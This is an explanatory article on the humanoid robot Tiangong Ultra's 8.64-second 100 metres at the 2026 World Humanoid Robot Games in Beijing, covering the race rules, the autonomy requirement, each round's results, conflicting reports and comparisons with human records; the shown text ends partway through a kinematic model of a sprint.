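# Tiangong Ultra's 8.64-second 100 metres at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

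## The Games, the robot and its maker

On 26 August 2026 the humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres for taller robots at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. It finished in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). The human world record is 9.58 seconds, set by Usain Bolt in Berlin in 2009. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid) made the robot.

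A humanoid robot is a machine with roughly the layout of a human body, and a competition has to define how closely it must match. For the first Games, in August 2025, the World Humanoid Robot Games' rulebook, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则（第一批）* (2025), required a torso, upper limbs and two legs with feet, though robots in contests that imitate jobs could use wheels instead of legs. When a runner or jumper was fully extended, the distance from its centre of gravity to its soles also had to be between 40 and 70 per cent of its height. These requirements covered only bodily layout, so a sprinter could qualify without working hands. Every robot also had to carry its own power supply.

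Such a robot moves its joints with actuators, units that each combine a motor, gearing and control electronics. Each actuator turns one joint, and a program called a motion-control policy coordinates them so that the robot can run. (In machine learning, a "policy" is a rule that turns observations into actions.) Many times a second, the policy reads sensor data, such as the angle of each joint and the tilt of the trunk, then computes a command for every joint and sends the commands to the actuators. Engineers train the policy rather than write it by hand. Eduardo Baptista, who reported on X-Humanoid for Reuters in September 2026, describes Tiangong Ultra's policy as a system that continuously adjusts joints and balance, so that the robot sprints upright with no operator directing each step.

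Autonomy at the Games refers to steering. A motion-control policy alone does not make a robot autonomous in this sense, because a person may still be steering with a handset while the policy keeps the robot on its feet. In 2025 teams could choose either wireless remote control, a category that included semi-autonomous running, or full autonomy. Operators in the remote-control category had to stay within a three-metre-wide strip beside the track. In the fully autonomous category, a person sent the starting command and then left the robot alone. The organisers multiplied the times of fully autonomous runners by 0.8, a large bonus for the harder option.

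The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced in April that the 100 metres would be a fully autonomous event, so teams could no longer choose whether their robots ran autonomously. Beijing News' *机器人运动会检录* (2026), a report from the check-in area at the Games, describes referees checking each runner for autonomy before it could go to the start. The only exceptions on the track were the 100-metre and 400-metre hurdles.

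### The Games

The Games ran from 22 to 26 August 2026 at the National Speed Skating Oval, a 2022 Winter Olympics venue nicknamed the "Ice Ribbon". The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), a preview for spectators, listed 666 teams and 2,056 robots in 51 events and 1,301 sessions. The 2025 Games had 280 teams and 487 sessions, and *Beijing games showcase robotics innovation* (Wang and Dong, 2025) put the number of robots at a little over 500. Teams came from 16 countries in both years, so the growth came from more teams per country.

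Thirty of the 51 events were competitive events, which covered athletics, football, gymnastics, martial arts, dance, freestyle fighting and, for the first time, weightlifting, tug-of-war and table tennis. The other 21, up from six a year earlier, were scenario events, which imitate jobs in hotels, homes, factories and emergencies. Eight of the 21 tested robot hands on fine work such as picking up beans and tightening screws, and six took place in realistic settings.

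One of the new scenario events, for example, reproduced the night shift in a supermarket. Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, explained it in Voice of China's *向上攀登、向下扎根！这届人形机器人运动会精彩纷呈* (2026). The robot first gathered the goods on a delivery slip and took them to a counter. It then checked the shelves for gaps and filled them from a restocking box. Finally, it looked for two items that customers had left in the wrong place and put them back. Nobody reset the robot between tasks. A sprint requires far less judgement than this but works the motors much harder.

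The organisers divided the track robots by size into a large group and a small group, each with its own final, which the 2025 rules had not done. Tiangong Ultra ran in the large group. The winner of the small-group 100 metres took 11.98 seconds, over three seconds longer than Tiangong Ultra. Other sports used different classes. Weightlifting had lightweight and heavyweight categories, while football, as Wang, Xia and Fu (2026) reported in *变大、变难、更好看！机器人足球赛迎来全新升级*, had a large group, a medium group and an under-19 group for secondary-school pupils. At check-in for the track events, referees measured each robot's height and inspected the bottoms of its feet, since the rules required rubber soles and banned spikes. Each robot could bring at most two human operators.

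The results can be confusing because they list teams, not robots. Tiangong Ultra is a model, and several teams entered copies of it. Team Tianzhuo's Tiangong Ultra was the first to beat Bolt's time, in a heat on the opening night, and Team Tianjiao's won the final. Robots of this model took both gold and silver in the final, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026). It is therefore safer to read "Tiangong Ultra ran 8.64 seconds" like a statement about a type of racing car than like one about an athlete. English-language reports also spell the model's name Tien Kung Ultra or TianGong Ultra.

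*World Humanoid Robot Games SHL*, an event page from the robot football competition RoboCup, lists four hosts of the Games: the Beijing municipal government, the state broadcaster China Media Group, the World Robot Cooperation Organization, and the board of RoboCup's Asia-Pacific confederation. A separate federation, launched on 17 August 2025 at the close of the first Games, sanctions the competition. *Federation for humanoid robot sports launches at World Humanoid Robot Games* (Wang, 2025) names four of its founders: the World Robot Cooperation Organization, RoboCup Asia-Pacific, the Global Digital Economy Cities Alliance and the Chinese Institute of Electronics. The first two are also hosts of the Games, so the people who stage the races overlap with the people who oversee them. This is not improper for a sport one year old, but it matters for any claim of a world record.

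### X-Humanoid

X-Humanoid was founded in November 2023 and has its headquarters in Yizhuang, a high-technology development zone in south-east Beijing. It has both state-owned and private investors. Baptista lists the robot maker UBTech, the electronics firm Xiaomi and the internet company Baidu among its backers. UBTech has the closest tie. Zhang (2026), in *百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录*, calls it a large shareholder in X-Humanoid and also the "general manager unit", meaning the shareholder responsible for general management.

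X-Humanoid has mixed ownership and two roles. It develops hardware, motion-control software and AI for the wider industry, much as a shared laboratory would, and it also sells its own robots. Its customers include universities, research institutes and companies exploring industrial uses. The size of this business is unclear because X-Humanoid has not disclosed how many robots it has sold or put to commercial use. According to Zhang, it won 15 gold, 12 silver and 18 bronze medals at the 2026 Games, placing first in the medal table.

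Three of its robots are relevant here. Tiangong Ultra, the full-size runner, weighs 75 kilograms. Besides the 100 metres, it won the large-group 400 metres in 2026, in 38.15 seconds. Tiangong Omni, a smaller general-purpose humanoid, won the small-group 400 metres in 45.66 seconds. Tianyi 2.0 has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base and is designed for handling objects. An engine factory in Beijing has tested it for lifting boxes.

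X-Humanoid also makes software for robots, including those from other makers. Its platform, Huisi Kaiwu, bundles ready-trained models with skills such as walking, grasping and opening doors, which developers can assemble by dragging blocks on a screen. One of the models is XR-1, which X-Humanoid released openly in early 2026. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, Tang Jian, described the software's two layers in an interview with Cheng (2026), *北京人形唐剑：“天工系”屡破纪录，机器人进工厂和家庭还有几道坎？*. The upper layer, which includes XR-1, can serve different bodies, and XR-1 works with seven of them, from single robot arms to wheeled machines and humanoids. Tang was much more guarded about the lower layer, motion control, because stiffness, damping and other settings need fine adjustment for each type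 of body, so each type ends up with its own controller.

The lower layer handles almost all of sprinting, so X-Humanoid cannot simply copy Tiangong Ultra's running policy to Tiangong Omni, let alone to a robot on wheels, even if the methods and experience carry over.

### Tiangong Ultra before the 2026 Games

Guo Yijie, who leads development of both Tiangong Ultra and Tiangong Omni, told Baptista that Tiangong Ultra started as an experiment in how far humanoid movement could go, but it became known through racing. In April 2025 it won Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. It averaged about 2.2 metres per second over 21.1 kilometres, a slow jog for a person. Carveth notes in *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19* that the robot needed three battery changes on the way.

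Accounts differ on how autonomous that run was. Press reports called it autonomous, but Tang, looking back in August 2026, called it semi-autonomous. He placed it at the start of a progression to fully autonomous track races at the 2025 Games and then to a 2026 programme in which most events were fully autonomous. His account probably deserves more weight, because he knows the system and, as chief technology officer, has little reason to understate what his own robot did. The half-marathon had its own regulations, but under the definitions in the 2025 Games rulebook, a semi-autonomous run would have counted as remote control.

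Four months later, at the 2025 Games, Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds, but it did not yet dominate the running events. Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025) credits Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, with four gold medals in running events, and a team using a Unitree H1 won the 400 metres in 1 minute 28.03 seconds. Global Times' report on the 2026 final gives the best 100 metres of 2025 as "over 12 seconds", which looks like a mistake, since China Daily, Euronews, the state broadcaster and the city government all give 21.50.

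If Tiangong Ultra ran fully autonomously in 2025, as Tang says, the organisers should have multiplied its time by 0.8 to get the official result. Neither Euronews nor Wang and Dong specify whether 21.50 seconds is the time before or after that adjustment. If it is the time after, the robot took about 26.9 seconds to finish and averaged 3.7 metres per second, not 4.7. This somewhat affects the size of the improvement by 2026, but the improvement is large either way.

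According to Li (2026), in *人形机器人运动会到底比什么？*, X-Humanoid gave Tiangong Ultra more powerful motors in its key joints between the two Games, reworked its build and cooling, and made its body lighter and more aerodynamic.

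## The three races, from 9.39 to 8.64 seconds

The large-group 100 metres had three rounds: heats on 22 August, semi-finals on 25 August and the final on 26 August. Tiangong Ultra robots ran the fastest time in each. Their closest rival was Lightning, a humanoid from the phone maker Honor. Lightning had won Beijing's half-marathon for robots in April 2026 in 50 minutes 26 seconds.

| Round | Tiangong Ultra | Average speed | Lightning |
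|---|---|---|---|
| Opening heat, 22 August | 9.39 s | 10.6 m/s | 9.47 s |
| Later heats | 9.34 s, 9.32 s | 10.7 m/s | – |
| Semi-final, 25 August | 8.86 s | 11.3 m/s | 8.94 s |
| Final, 26 August | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s | – |

### How a race works

For 2026 the organisers cut the time limit for the 100 metres from three minutes to one. They also appointed 223 referees, 100 more than the year before, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. The detailed rules in the next four paragraphs come from the World Humanoid Robot Games rulebook for 2025, and some may have changed since.

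In 2025 the robots ran on an indoor oval with straights of 110.43 metres, so a 100-metre race took up nearly a whole straight. The track had nine lanes, each 1.22 metres wide. Robots raced in lanes 2, 4, 6 and 8, with the odd-numbered lanes as buffers. That left room for four runners, and the 2025 final had two Tiangong Ultras and two Unitree H1s (Yu, 2025, *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*). The 2026 final had five runners, so the organisers had evidently changed the layout. A robot that strayed into a buffer or another lane was penalised only if it got in another robot's way, with a five-second penalty each time.

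Every robot started standing and had to keep both feet on the ground between the call to the marks and the gun. Lifting a foot brought a yellow card and a two-second penalty. An operator sent the start command after the gun. The robot's time ended when any part of its torso reached the finish line. The head, neck, arms and legs did not count.

If a robot fell, its operators could ask a referee for permission to go onto the track and stand it up. The clock kept running, and they risked a 30-second penalty if they got in another robot's way. Nobody could change a battery during a race.

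Time penalties of some kind still applied in 2026. Tiangong Omni's winning time of 45.66 seconds in the small-group 400 metres included one, according to Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026). Penalties matter far more now that the robots are faster. A two-second penalty would have turned 8.64 seconds into 10.64, slower than Lightning's time in either of the earlier rounds. In 2025, when the winner took 21.50 seconds, its rivals could lose two seconds and still have a chance of a medal.

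### Did the sprinters have to be fully autonomous?

Only fully autonomous robots could enter the 100 metres. The announcement in April made this clear, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to Run in Beijing in August!* (2026) stated it more explicitly in June. Ten days later the organisers extended the requirement to the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the 4 × 100-metre relay, according to Yang Na's *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级* (2026).

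One sentence published during the Games seems to contradict this, but only because its wording is ambiguous. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) says full autonomy applies to all track events except "the 100-meter and 400-meter hurdles", which could be read as including the flat 100 metres. Both exceptions are hurdles races, since the city government's preview of 15 August lists them as "the 100m and 400m hurdle races".

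"Hurdles" is also a loose translation of these events' Chinese name, which means obstacle races. In the 2025 version over 100 metres, only one of the ten obstacles was a hurdle. The others included gravel, stairs and a narrow beam. The 400-metre version, new in 2026, had 16 obstacles, including tyres and a tunnel to crawl through. Every robot in the 400-metre final ran under remote control, according to 央视新闻's *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service. The exception in Xinhua's sentence therefore fits the obstacle races, and there is no good reason to apply it to the sprint.

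The 8.64 seconds is probably the actual running time, without the 0.8 multiplier that the organisers applied to fully autonomous runners in 2025. With that multiplier, 8.64 seconds would mean an actual run of 10.80 seconds. A multiplier that rewards autonomy has no purpose in a race where every runner is autonomous, and the organisers dropped it in June even for the obstacle races, where teams could still choose whether to run autonomously.

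Lightning's times offer an independent check on whether the reported times were adjusted. *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (Majumdar, 2026) reported that Lightning ran a practice 100 metres in 9.32 seconds before the Games. Competition scoring presumably did not affect that time. Lightning then ran 9.47 in its heat. If that figure were adjusted, its actual time would have been 11.84 seconds, about two and a half seconds slower than in practice. It is much simpler to suppose that both figures are plain clock times.

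A fully autonomous sprinter also has to keep to its lane by itself. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at X-Humanoid, told Beijing News that Tiangong Ultra followed the painted lane lines in 2025, but in 2026 worked out its position on a map of the venue, so it could hold its lane at high speed without looking at the lines. Han's account of 2025 supports Tang Jian's statement that the robot was already running autonomously that year.

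### The heats

The first heat was part of the opening ceremony, but it was also a round of the competition. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) and Baptista both list it as a preliminary. Some reports treat it as a demonstration because it took place during the ceremony. For instance, 华 and 孙 (2026), in *8.86秒！天工机器人两度刷新人形机器人百米赛事纪录*, place the 9.39 seconds in a display segment.

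Team Tianzhuo's Tiangong Ultra won in 9.39 seconds. Lightning was second in 9.47, and a Unitree robot third in 12.41, according to humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint*. Tiangong Ultra won by 0.08 seconds, or roughly a metre at the robots' finishing speed. Third place was about three seconds further back, so very fast running was not yet common even among well-known makers. Honor had lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres, to 1.05 metres, after the half-marathon to prepare for the shorter distance.

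Lightning led early on, and Tiangong Ultra passed it only near the finish. Guo Yijie, whom Reuters calls Jack Guo, said after the heat that Tiangong Ultra started and accelerated more slowly than Lightning but had a higher top speed, so it made up ground in the second half (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'*, 2026). He later told Baptista that the robot's heavier legs held it back at first, but that once it passed about 10 metres per second, it could keep gaining speed and catch its rivals.

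Beijing News reported that other teams' Tiangong Ultras ran 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in later heats, despite some mistakes at the start. The fastest time of the first round was therefore 9.32 seconds. Most accounts go straight from 9.39 to 8.86, which makes the improvement by the semi-final look slightly larger than it was.

### The semi-final

Between rounds, X-Humanoid's engineers went back to their test site, tried faster running programs and adjusted the controls for navigation and running. They worked through several nights. Baptista describes robots stumbling and crashing as the teams pushed them, while crews made repairs and backup machines stood in. The start was the obvious place to save time. Guo had already said in 新京报's *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026) that his team tuned the robot separately for each distance, for quick acceleration in the 100 metres and for speed on the bends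 in the 400 and 1,500 metres.

Guo estimated that the team had cut about half a second from the robot's starting response by the semi-final. The team then worked on outright speed. Tiangong Ultra's time fell by 0.53 seconds between the opening heat and the semi-final, from 9.39 to 8.86. If the whole half-second came off after the heat, the faster start explains nearly all of the improvement, and the robot ran at about the same pace in both races after starting.

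Guo's figure is an estimate, however, and Baptista does not say whether the half-second is measured against the heat or an earlier test. The robot also used a different running program in each round, so the start was not the only change. Lightning improved by exactly the same amount, from 9.47 to 8.94 seconds. Honor may have made its own improvements, and both makers may also have gained from something they had in common, such as more practice with the starting procedure.

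That procedure may have left room to cut the time. If the organisers kept the 2025 arrangement, an operator had to hear the gun and send a command before the robot could move. The official time would then include the operator's reaction as well as the robot's, so a quicker operator would have lowered it even if the robot was no faster. Baptista does not break down the half-second, so it is unclear how much of it, if any, came from this step.

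Reports agree on the times but disagree about which of the two rivals ran first. 快科技's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026), a technology site's account, reports that Lightning set a Games record of 8.94 seconds and Tiangong Ultra then beat it with 8.86. But 第一财经's *8.86秒！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026), a business outlet's summary of the state broadcaster's report, puts the 8.86 in the first group of the round. Global Times, writing before the final, described the opening night as the only time the two machines had met, which implies that they ran in different groups on 25 August. If both details are right, Lightning ran after Tiangong Ultra and its 8.94 was never a record. This order seems more likely, since the business outlet published its report on the evening of the race and the technology site only after midnight.

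Global Times calls this round a repechage, which usually means a second chance for competitors who have lost. The Chinese word, *fusai*, can mean the round that follows the heats, and "semi-final" is the better translation here.

### The final

On the morning of the final, the team was still testing a newly trained running program. It had worked repeatedly in trials but failed on the competition track. Robots of the same model also behaved differently from one another. Guo told Baptista that he relaxed only when the robot had started smoothly and passed the 50-metre mark.

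Five teams ran in the final: Feileishen, Tianxiao, Tianjiao, Jinghong Power and Fenghuo Shandian. Tianjiao's Tiangong Ultra won in 8.64 seconds. It again overtook late, but more decisively, which Baptista attributes to a faster reaction at the start combined with late acceleration. The further gain of 0.22 seconds over the semi-final therefore probably came from both the start and the later part of the race. Several robots, including the winner, hit a padded barrier beyond the finish line.

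The winning margin was 0.08 seconds in each of the two earlier rounds, but the margin in the final is harder to establish. Xu Yanan's captions in Xinhua's photo report *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026) name all five finalists and the bronze medallist, Fenghuo Shandian, but give only the winner's time. Global Times and AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) also give only the winner's time.

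### Conflicting names and numbers

Tiangong Ultra ran under at least three team names in the 100 metres: Tianzhuo, Tianjiao and Tianxiao. Honor's robot, Lightning, also ran under several team names in other races. All three of Tiangong Ultra's opponents in the large-group 400-metre final were Lightnings, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). They finished in 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds for the teams Zhuifeng Zaizai, Jinghong Power and Honor Shuangchi. The likely reason is that the 2025 rulebook allowed each team only one robot per event, so several copies of a model could enter the same race only under different team names.

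Xinhua credits both gold and silver to Team Tianjiao, which would have broken the one-robot limit if the limit still applied. But Xu's captions list Tianjiao and Tianxiao as separate teams, and Wang Hongliu (2026), in *工程师解密人形机器人百米跑，为啥最后都要“撞墙”*, identifies the engineer Gao Dawei as a member of the Tianxiao team working on Tiangong Ultra. Tianxiao's robot therefore most likely won silver. The bronze probably went to a Lightning, since *shandian* in the team's name is Chinese for lightning, though a name is only weak evidence of which machine a team used.

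AP is right that one model ran 9.39, 8.86 and 8.64 seconds, but team Tianzhuo's robot ran the first time and team Tianjiao's ran the last. Copies of the model differed enough to trouble their own engineers, so some of the improvement between rounds could reflect a better individual machine. The three times are good evidence of how fast the model could run with the team's latest software, but weaker evidence of how much any one change to that software achieved.

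华 and 孙, the state broadcaster, Global Times, AP and Baptista all give the semi-final time as 8.86 seconds, and their figure should be preferred to any report of 8.83 or 8.85. The time of 8.84 seconds reported for the final is a mistake. AP published it first and then corrected it to 8.64, according to humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra lowers 100 meter record again to 8.64 seconds*, but copies of the uncorrected story may still be circulating. Lightning's practice run before the Games and a Tiangong Ultra's heat were both timed at 9.32 seconds.

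Global Times mistakenly gave the best 100 metres of 2025 as "over 12 seconds". That figure may have started as the difference between two times, since 21.50 minus 9.39 is 12.11, and humanoid.guide described the improvement after the opening heat as a cut of more than 12 seconds. The fastest run of 2025 may have been quicker than 21.50, because Yu reports that the Unitree H1s had finished their semi-finals in nearly 20 seconds.

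## What the robot records can be compared with

The 100 metres was one of several events at the Games in which robots beat a human world record. Some of these comparisons are between fairly similar events, but others are between different ones. In the table below, "host" marks figures published by the city government or the state broadcaster, which both host the Games, and "press" marks figures known only from other news reports. The 2025 Games had no size groups, so the table lists that year's winners beside the large robots.

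| Event | Best robot, 2026 | Winner, 2025 | Men's world record | Origin of 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, large group | 8.64 s | 21.50 s | 9.58 s (Usain Bolt, 2009) | Host |
| 100 m, small group | 11.98 s | – | 9.58 s | Host |
| 400 m, large group | 38.15 s | 1:28.03 | 43.03 s (Wayde van Niekerk, 2016) | Press |
| 400 m, small group | 45.66 s | – | 43.03 s | Host |
| 1,500 m | 2:21.64 | 6:34.40 | 3:26.00 (Hicham El Guerrouj, 1998) | Host |
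| Standing high jump | 3.40 m | 0.96 m | 2.45 m, with a run-up (Javier Sotomayor, 1993) | Host |
| Standing long jump | 4.83 m | 1.25 m | No official record | Press |
| Long jump | 7.97 m | – | 8.95 m (Mike Powell, 1991) | Press |

The times for the 100 metres, the 1,500 metres and the small-group 400 metres are from the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). The large-group 400 metres time is from Xinhua's captions in *Robot "Tiangong" breaks men's 400m world record* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

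UBTech, the large shareholder in X-Humanoid, has an interest in publicising the two standing jumps, but both figures also appear in news reports. CRI's *로봇 제자리 높이뛰기 최고성적 3.4미터 달성* (2026), from the state broadcaster's Korean service, reports that Team Tianzhuo won the high jump final on 25 August with 3.4 metres. People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), a round-up by Global Times reporters, gives both figures, 3.40 and 4.83 metres.

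Two larger claims are harder to confirm. Zhang, whose article used pictures and video from UBTech, credits the Tiangong robots with breaking human records 34 times, and Tiangong Ultra with nine world records in the 100 metres alone. Only a handful of human records could be broken, so the 34 presumably counts every run or jump that beat a human mark, whichever copy of the robot made it. That makes it a poor guide to how many separate records were broken.

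### Events in which the robots did not beat people

The small group was for robots under 1.4 metres tall, according to TVB News' *12 gold medals awarded on second day of World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Neither of its winning times in the table beats the men's record, but Tiangong Omni's 45.66 seconds in the 400 metres included a time penalty of unknown size. If the penalty was two seconds, as for a false start in 2025, the robot ran the distance in 43.66 seconds, still slower than van Niekerk. If it was five seconds, as for getting in another robot's way, the robot ran it in 40.66 seconds, faster than the human record.

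Results were much weaker in events that reward coordination or strength. Global Times' *China’s humanoid robots break records at WHRG* (2026) reports that Team Tiangong won the 4 × 100-metre relay, in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, because no other team finished. Its average speed was 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, and it took more than six times as long as one Tiangong Ultra needed to run 400 metres. A team member explained that the robots are tall and bulky and that the track was only 2.1 metres wide. If both robots followed their planned movements during the handover, their bodies could overlap and collide.

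TVB News' *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games wraps up in Beijing* (2026) reports that the weightlifting winner lifted 16 kilograms. Male Olympic weightlifters lift more than ten times as much. The smallest humanoid at the Games, the 80-centimetre "Little Milk Bottle", jumped about 19 centimetres in the standing high jump. The records therefore describe only a few top machines, most of them built by X-Humanoid.

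One new event, a five-part contest, has no human counterpart. According to Zhang, Team Tianjiao won it in 7 minutes 38 seconds with a Tiangong Ultra, which had to run, carry a weight, pass an object, grasp a target and get round obstacles without human control. Tianjiao, a joint team of Peking University and X-Humanoid, also won the large-group 100 metres.

### The longer the race, the larger the lead

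Average speeds make the running events easier to compare. The last row of this table is from Beijing's half-marathon for robots in April 2026, which Honor's Lightning won.

| Distance | Robot | Human record | Robot faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 11.57 m/s | 10.44 m/s | 11% |
| 400 m | 10.49 m/s | 9.30 m/s | 13% |
| 1,500 m | 10.59 m/s | 7.28 m/s | 45% |
| Half-marathon | 6.97 m/s | 6.13 m/s | 14% |

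The sprint had most of the attention, but the 1,500 metres was the more lopsided result. Human runners have to slow down a great deal between 100 and 1,500 metres because they tire. Tiangong Ultra lost less than a tenth of its average speed, and it was even slightly quicker over 1,500 metres than over 400, probably because the slow standing start took up a smaller part of the race. Nor was it alone. China Daily's *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that 35 robots ran the distance in seven heats and that the next two finishers took 2:30.00 and 2:30.22, both nearly a minute inside El Guerrouj's time. (It gives the winner 2:21.63, a hundredth less than the city government does.)

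The lead is much smaller again in the half-marathon. Motors do not tire as muscles do, but they heat up and batteries run down, which limits a robot over a long distance. The comparison across the rows is rough, because Lightning is a different robot and ran four months earlier, on roads.

### Standing jumps and running jumps

The high jump is the loosest comparison from the Games. The robot jumped from a standstill, whereas Sotomayor cleared 2.45 metres with a run-up, taking off from one foot and going over the bar backwards in a Fosbury flop. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) explains that a run-up helps a person jump higher by turning forward speed into height.

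This difference favours the human side. A human jump from a standstill is a better comparison. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* puts a 2-metre robot jump about 30 centimetres above the human record, which implies a human best of about 1.7 metres. Tiangong Ultra jumped about twice that height, but only 39 per cent higher than Sotomayor.

Robots' jumps are also measured differently. Cui Jie, a referee, told Global Times that officials fix a chip or tag to the lowest point of the robot's body and scan it with an instrument to find the height it reaches. A human high jumper only has to clear a bar without knocking it off, and the flop lets the head, hips and feet pass over one after another. The athlete's whole body never has to be above the bar at once, whereas a robot is credited only with the height of its lowest point.

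The chip could overstate the height of a robot's jump if it sits on a foot, because folding the legs in mid-air raises the chip without raising the trunk. The speed needed to throw a body up by a height h is √(2gh), where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². For 3.40 metres, that is 8.2 metres per second. If folding the legs supplied, say, 80 centimetres of the height, the robot would have needed only 7.1 metres per second. People also fold their legs in standing jumps, so this does not remove the robot's lead over them.

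Many reports give the robots' high jump as 2.88 metres instead of 3.40. Both figures are real. Xinhua's *Robot athletes break human records, heralding embodied AI revolution* (2026) places the lower one, 2.8843 metres, in an exhibition on the opening night. The 3.40 metres came three days later in the final, and should count as the Games record because it was set in competition. The jumps were evidently higher than some people had expected the equipment to measure. Chen Bin, another referee, wondered in Xinhua's *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (2026) what would happen if a robot jumped "beyond the measuring scale".

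The long jump is more confusing because there were two events. *World Humanoid Robot Games, l'oro nel salto in lungo* (2026), from the Italian news agency LaPresse, reports that Team Tianjiao's robot won gold with jumps of 7.32, 7.62 and 7.97 metres. The article does not specify whether the robot took a run-up, but the robot almost certainly took one, since the winning distance in the separate standing long jump was only 4.83 metres. If so, its best jump is reasonably comparable with Powell's 8.95 metres, and was almost a metre shorter. Only six of the 21 teams recorded a valid attempt.

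People's Daily Online compares this year's standing long jump of 4.83 metres with one of 1.25 metres in 2025, nearly a fourfold improvement. The Beijing Municipal Government compares the same 1.25 metres with this year's jumps of over 7 metres, but that comparison is unsound because those were not standing jumps. World Athletics, the governing body of human athletics, keeps no record for the standing long jump, which left the Olympic programme after 1912. One well-known human mark is 3.73 metres, set by the American football player Byron Jones in 2015.

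### What makes a human record official

A fast time becomes a human world record only after World Athletics ratifies it. Officials check how the athlete achieved it and can refuse it even if the timing was accurate. Carveth cites the half-marathon that Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda ran in Barcelona in February 2025 in 56 minutes 42 seconds. World Athletics refused to recognise the time because the pace vehicle had shielded him from the wind. The official record is the 57:20 that Kiplimo ran in Lisbon in March 2026, which is 38 seconds slower.

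Nobody outside the robot industry and the organisers checked Tiangong Ultra's times. *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) gives the organiser and the robot makers as its sources for the opening night's records. The federation that sanctions the Games would not count as an outside body either, because it overlaps with the hosts.

Humanoid Guide's *X-Humanoid posts 9.39 second 100 meter run in Beijing* (2026) listed what AP's first report had left out: the robot's model, size, weight and degree of autonomy, the competition rules, and the method of timing. Later reports supplied the model, the autonomy requirement and some of the rules. The method of timing is still unclear. Results to a hundredth of a second suggest an electronic system, but a precise figure can still be inaccurate. The exhibition high jump, for instance, was given as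 2.8843 metres, and judging a jump does not require precision to a tenth of a millimetre.

The lack of ratification matters more for the opening-night time than for the final. The opening night's 9.39 seconds beat Bolt's time by only 0.19 seconds. If it was timed by hand, that margin would disappear, because athletics usually adds 0.24 seconds to a hand-timed sprint when comparing it with an electronic time. The 8.64 seconds of the final beat Bolt by 0.94 seconds, which no ordinary timing error could explain. Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026) adds that all five finalists finished in under 9.58 seconds. Only a very large fault affecting every lane could have made all five wrongly appear faster than Bolt. The lack of ratification is therefore a good reason to doubt the last few hundredths of a second, but it gives little reason to doubt that the robots were faster than Bolt.

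### Limits on equipment

Equipment is a more serious problem for the comparison because accurate timing does not solve it. World Athletics has capped shoe soles at 20 millimetres thick in all track and field events since November 2024. The American federation, USATF, enforces a 40-millimetre limit on the road. According to Carveth, Rajpaul Pannu finished first in the 2025 national 100-mile championships but lost the title because his shoes measured 48 millimetres at the heel.

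Honor added 10 centimetres to Lightning's legs before the Games, five times the maximum sole thickness allowed for a human sprinter. Longer legs do not automatically make a robot faster, since they are also heavier and harder to swing, but no human runner can change leg length to suit a shorter race. Human sprinters and half-marathon runners are usually different people with different builds.

Carveth slightly overstates the case in saying that robot racing has no equivalent to the rules on shoes. The 2025 rules restricted a robot's proportions, and in 2026 referees also checked its soles. But those rules allow such a wide range of proportions that a maker can alter a robot considerably without breaking them, and they don't limit motor power.

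The robots' lanes may also have been wider than the 1.22-metre lanes that human sprinters use and the robots used in 2025. A member of Team Tiangong gave a width of 2.1 metres for the relay lanes, which suggests a new layout. Five lanes of that width take up 10.5 metres, slightly less than the nine narrow lanes of 2025. This layout would also explain how five robots could run in the final. A wider lane leaves more room for steering errors, though it does not in itself make a robot faster.

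### A model of the sprint

An average speed does not show who would be ahead at each point of a race between Bolt and the robot. A simple model of a sprint gives an idea. It assumes that a runner's speed rises quickly at first and then levels off towards a maximum:

v(t) = V(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here v(t) is the speed t seconds after the runner starts to move, V is the top speed, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The time constant τ (tau) measures how slowly the runner gets going: after τ seconds, the speed has reached 63 per cent of V. Adding up the speed over time gives the distance covered:

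x(t) = V[t − τ(1 − e^(−t/τ))]

Once the runner is close to top speed, the exponential term almost vanishes and the distance is roughly V(t − τ). A runner who starts from a standstill therefore takes about τ seconds longer than one who crosses the start line already at that speed.

Bolt's V is about 12.4 metres per second. Carveth gives his peak in Berlin as 12.42, between 60 and 80 metres. At 12.4 metres per second, 100 metres takes 8.06 seconds. Subtracting that and his reaction time of 0.146 seconds from his 9.58 leaves 1.37 seconds lost while getting up to speed, so τ is about 1.4 seconds.

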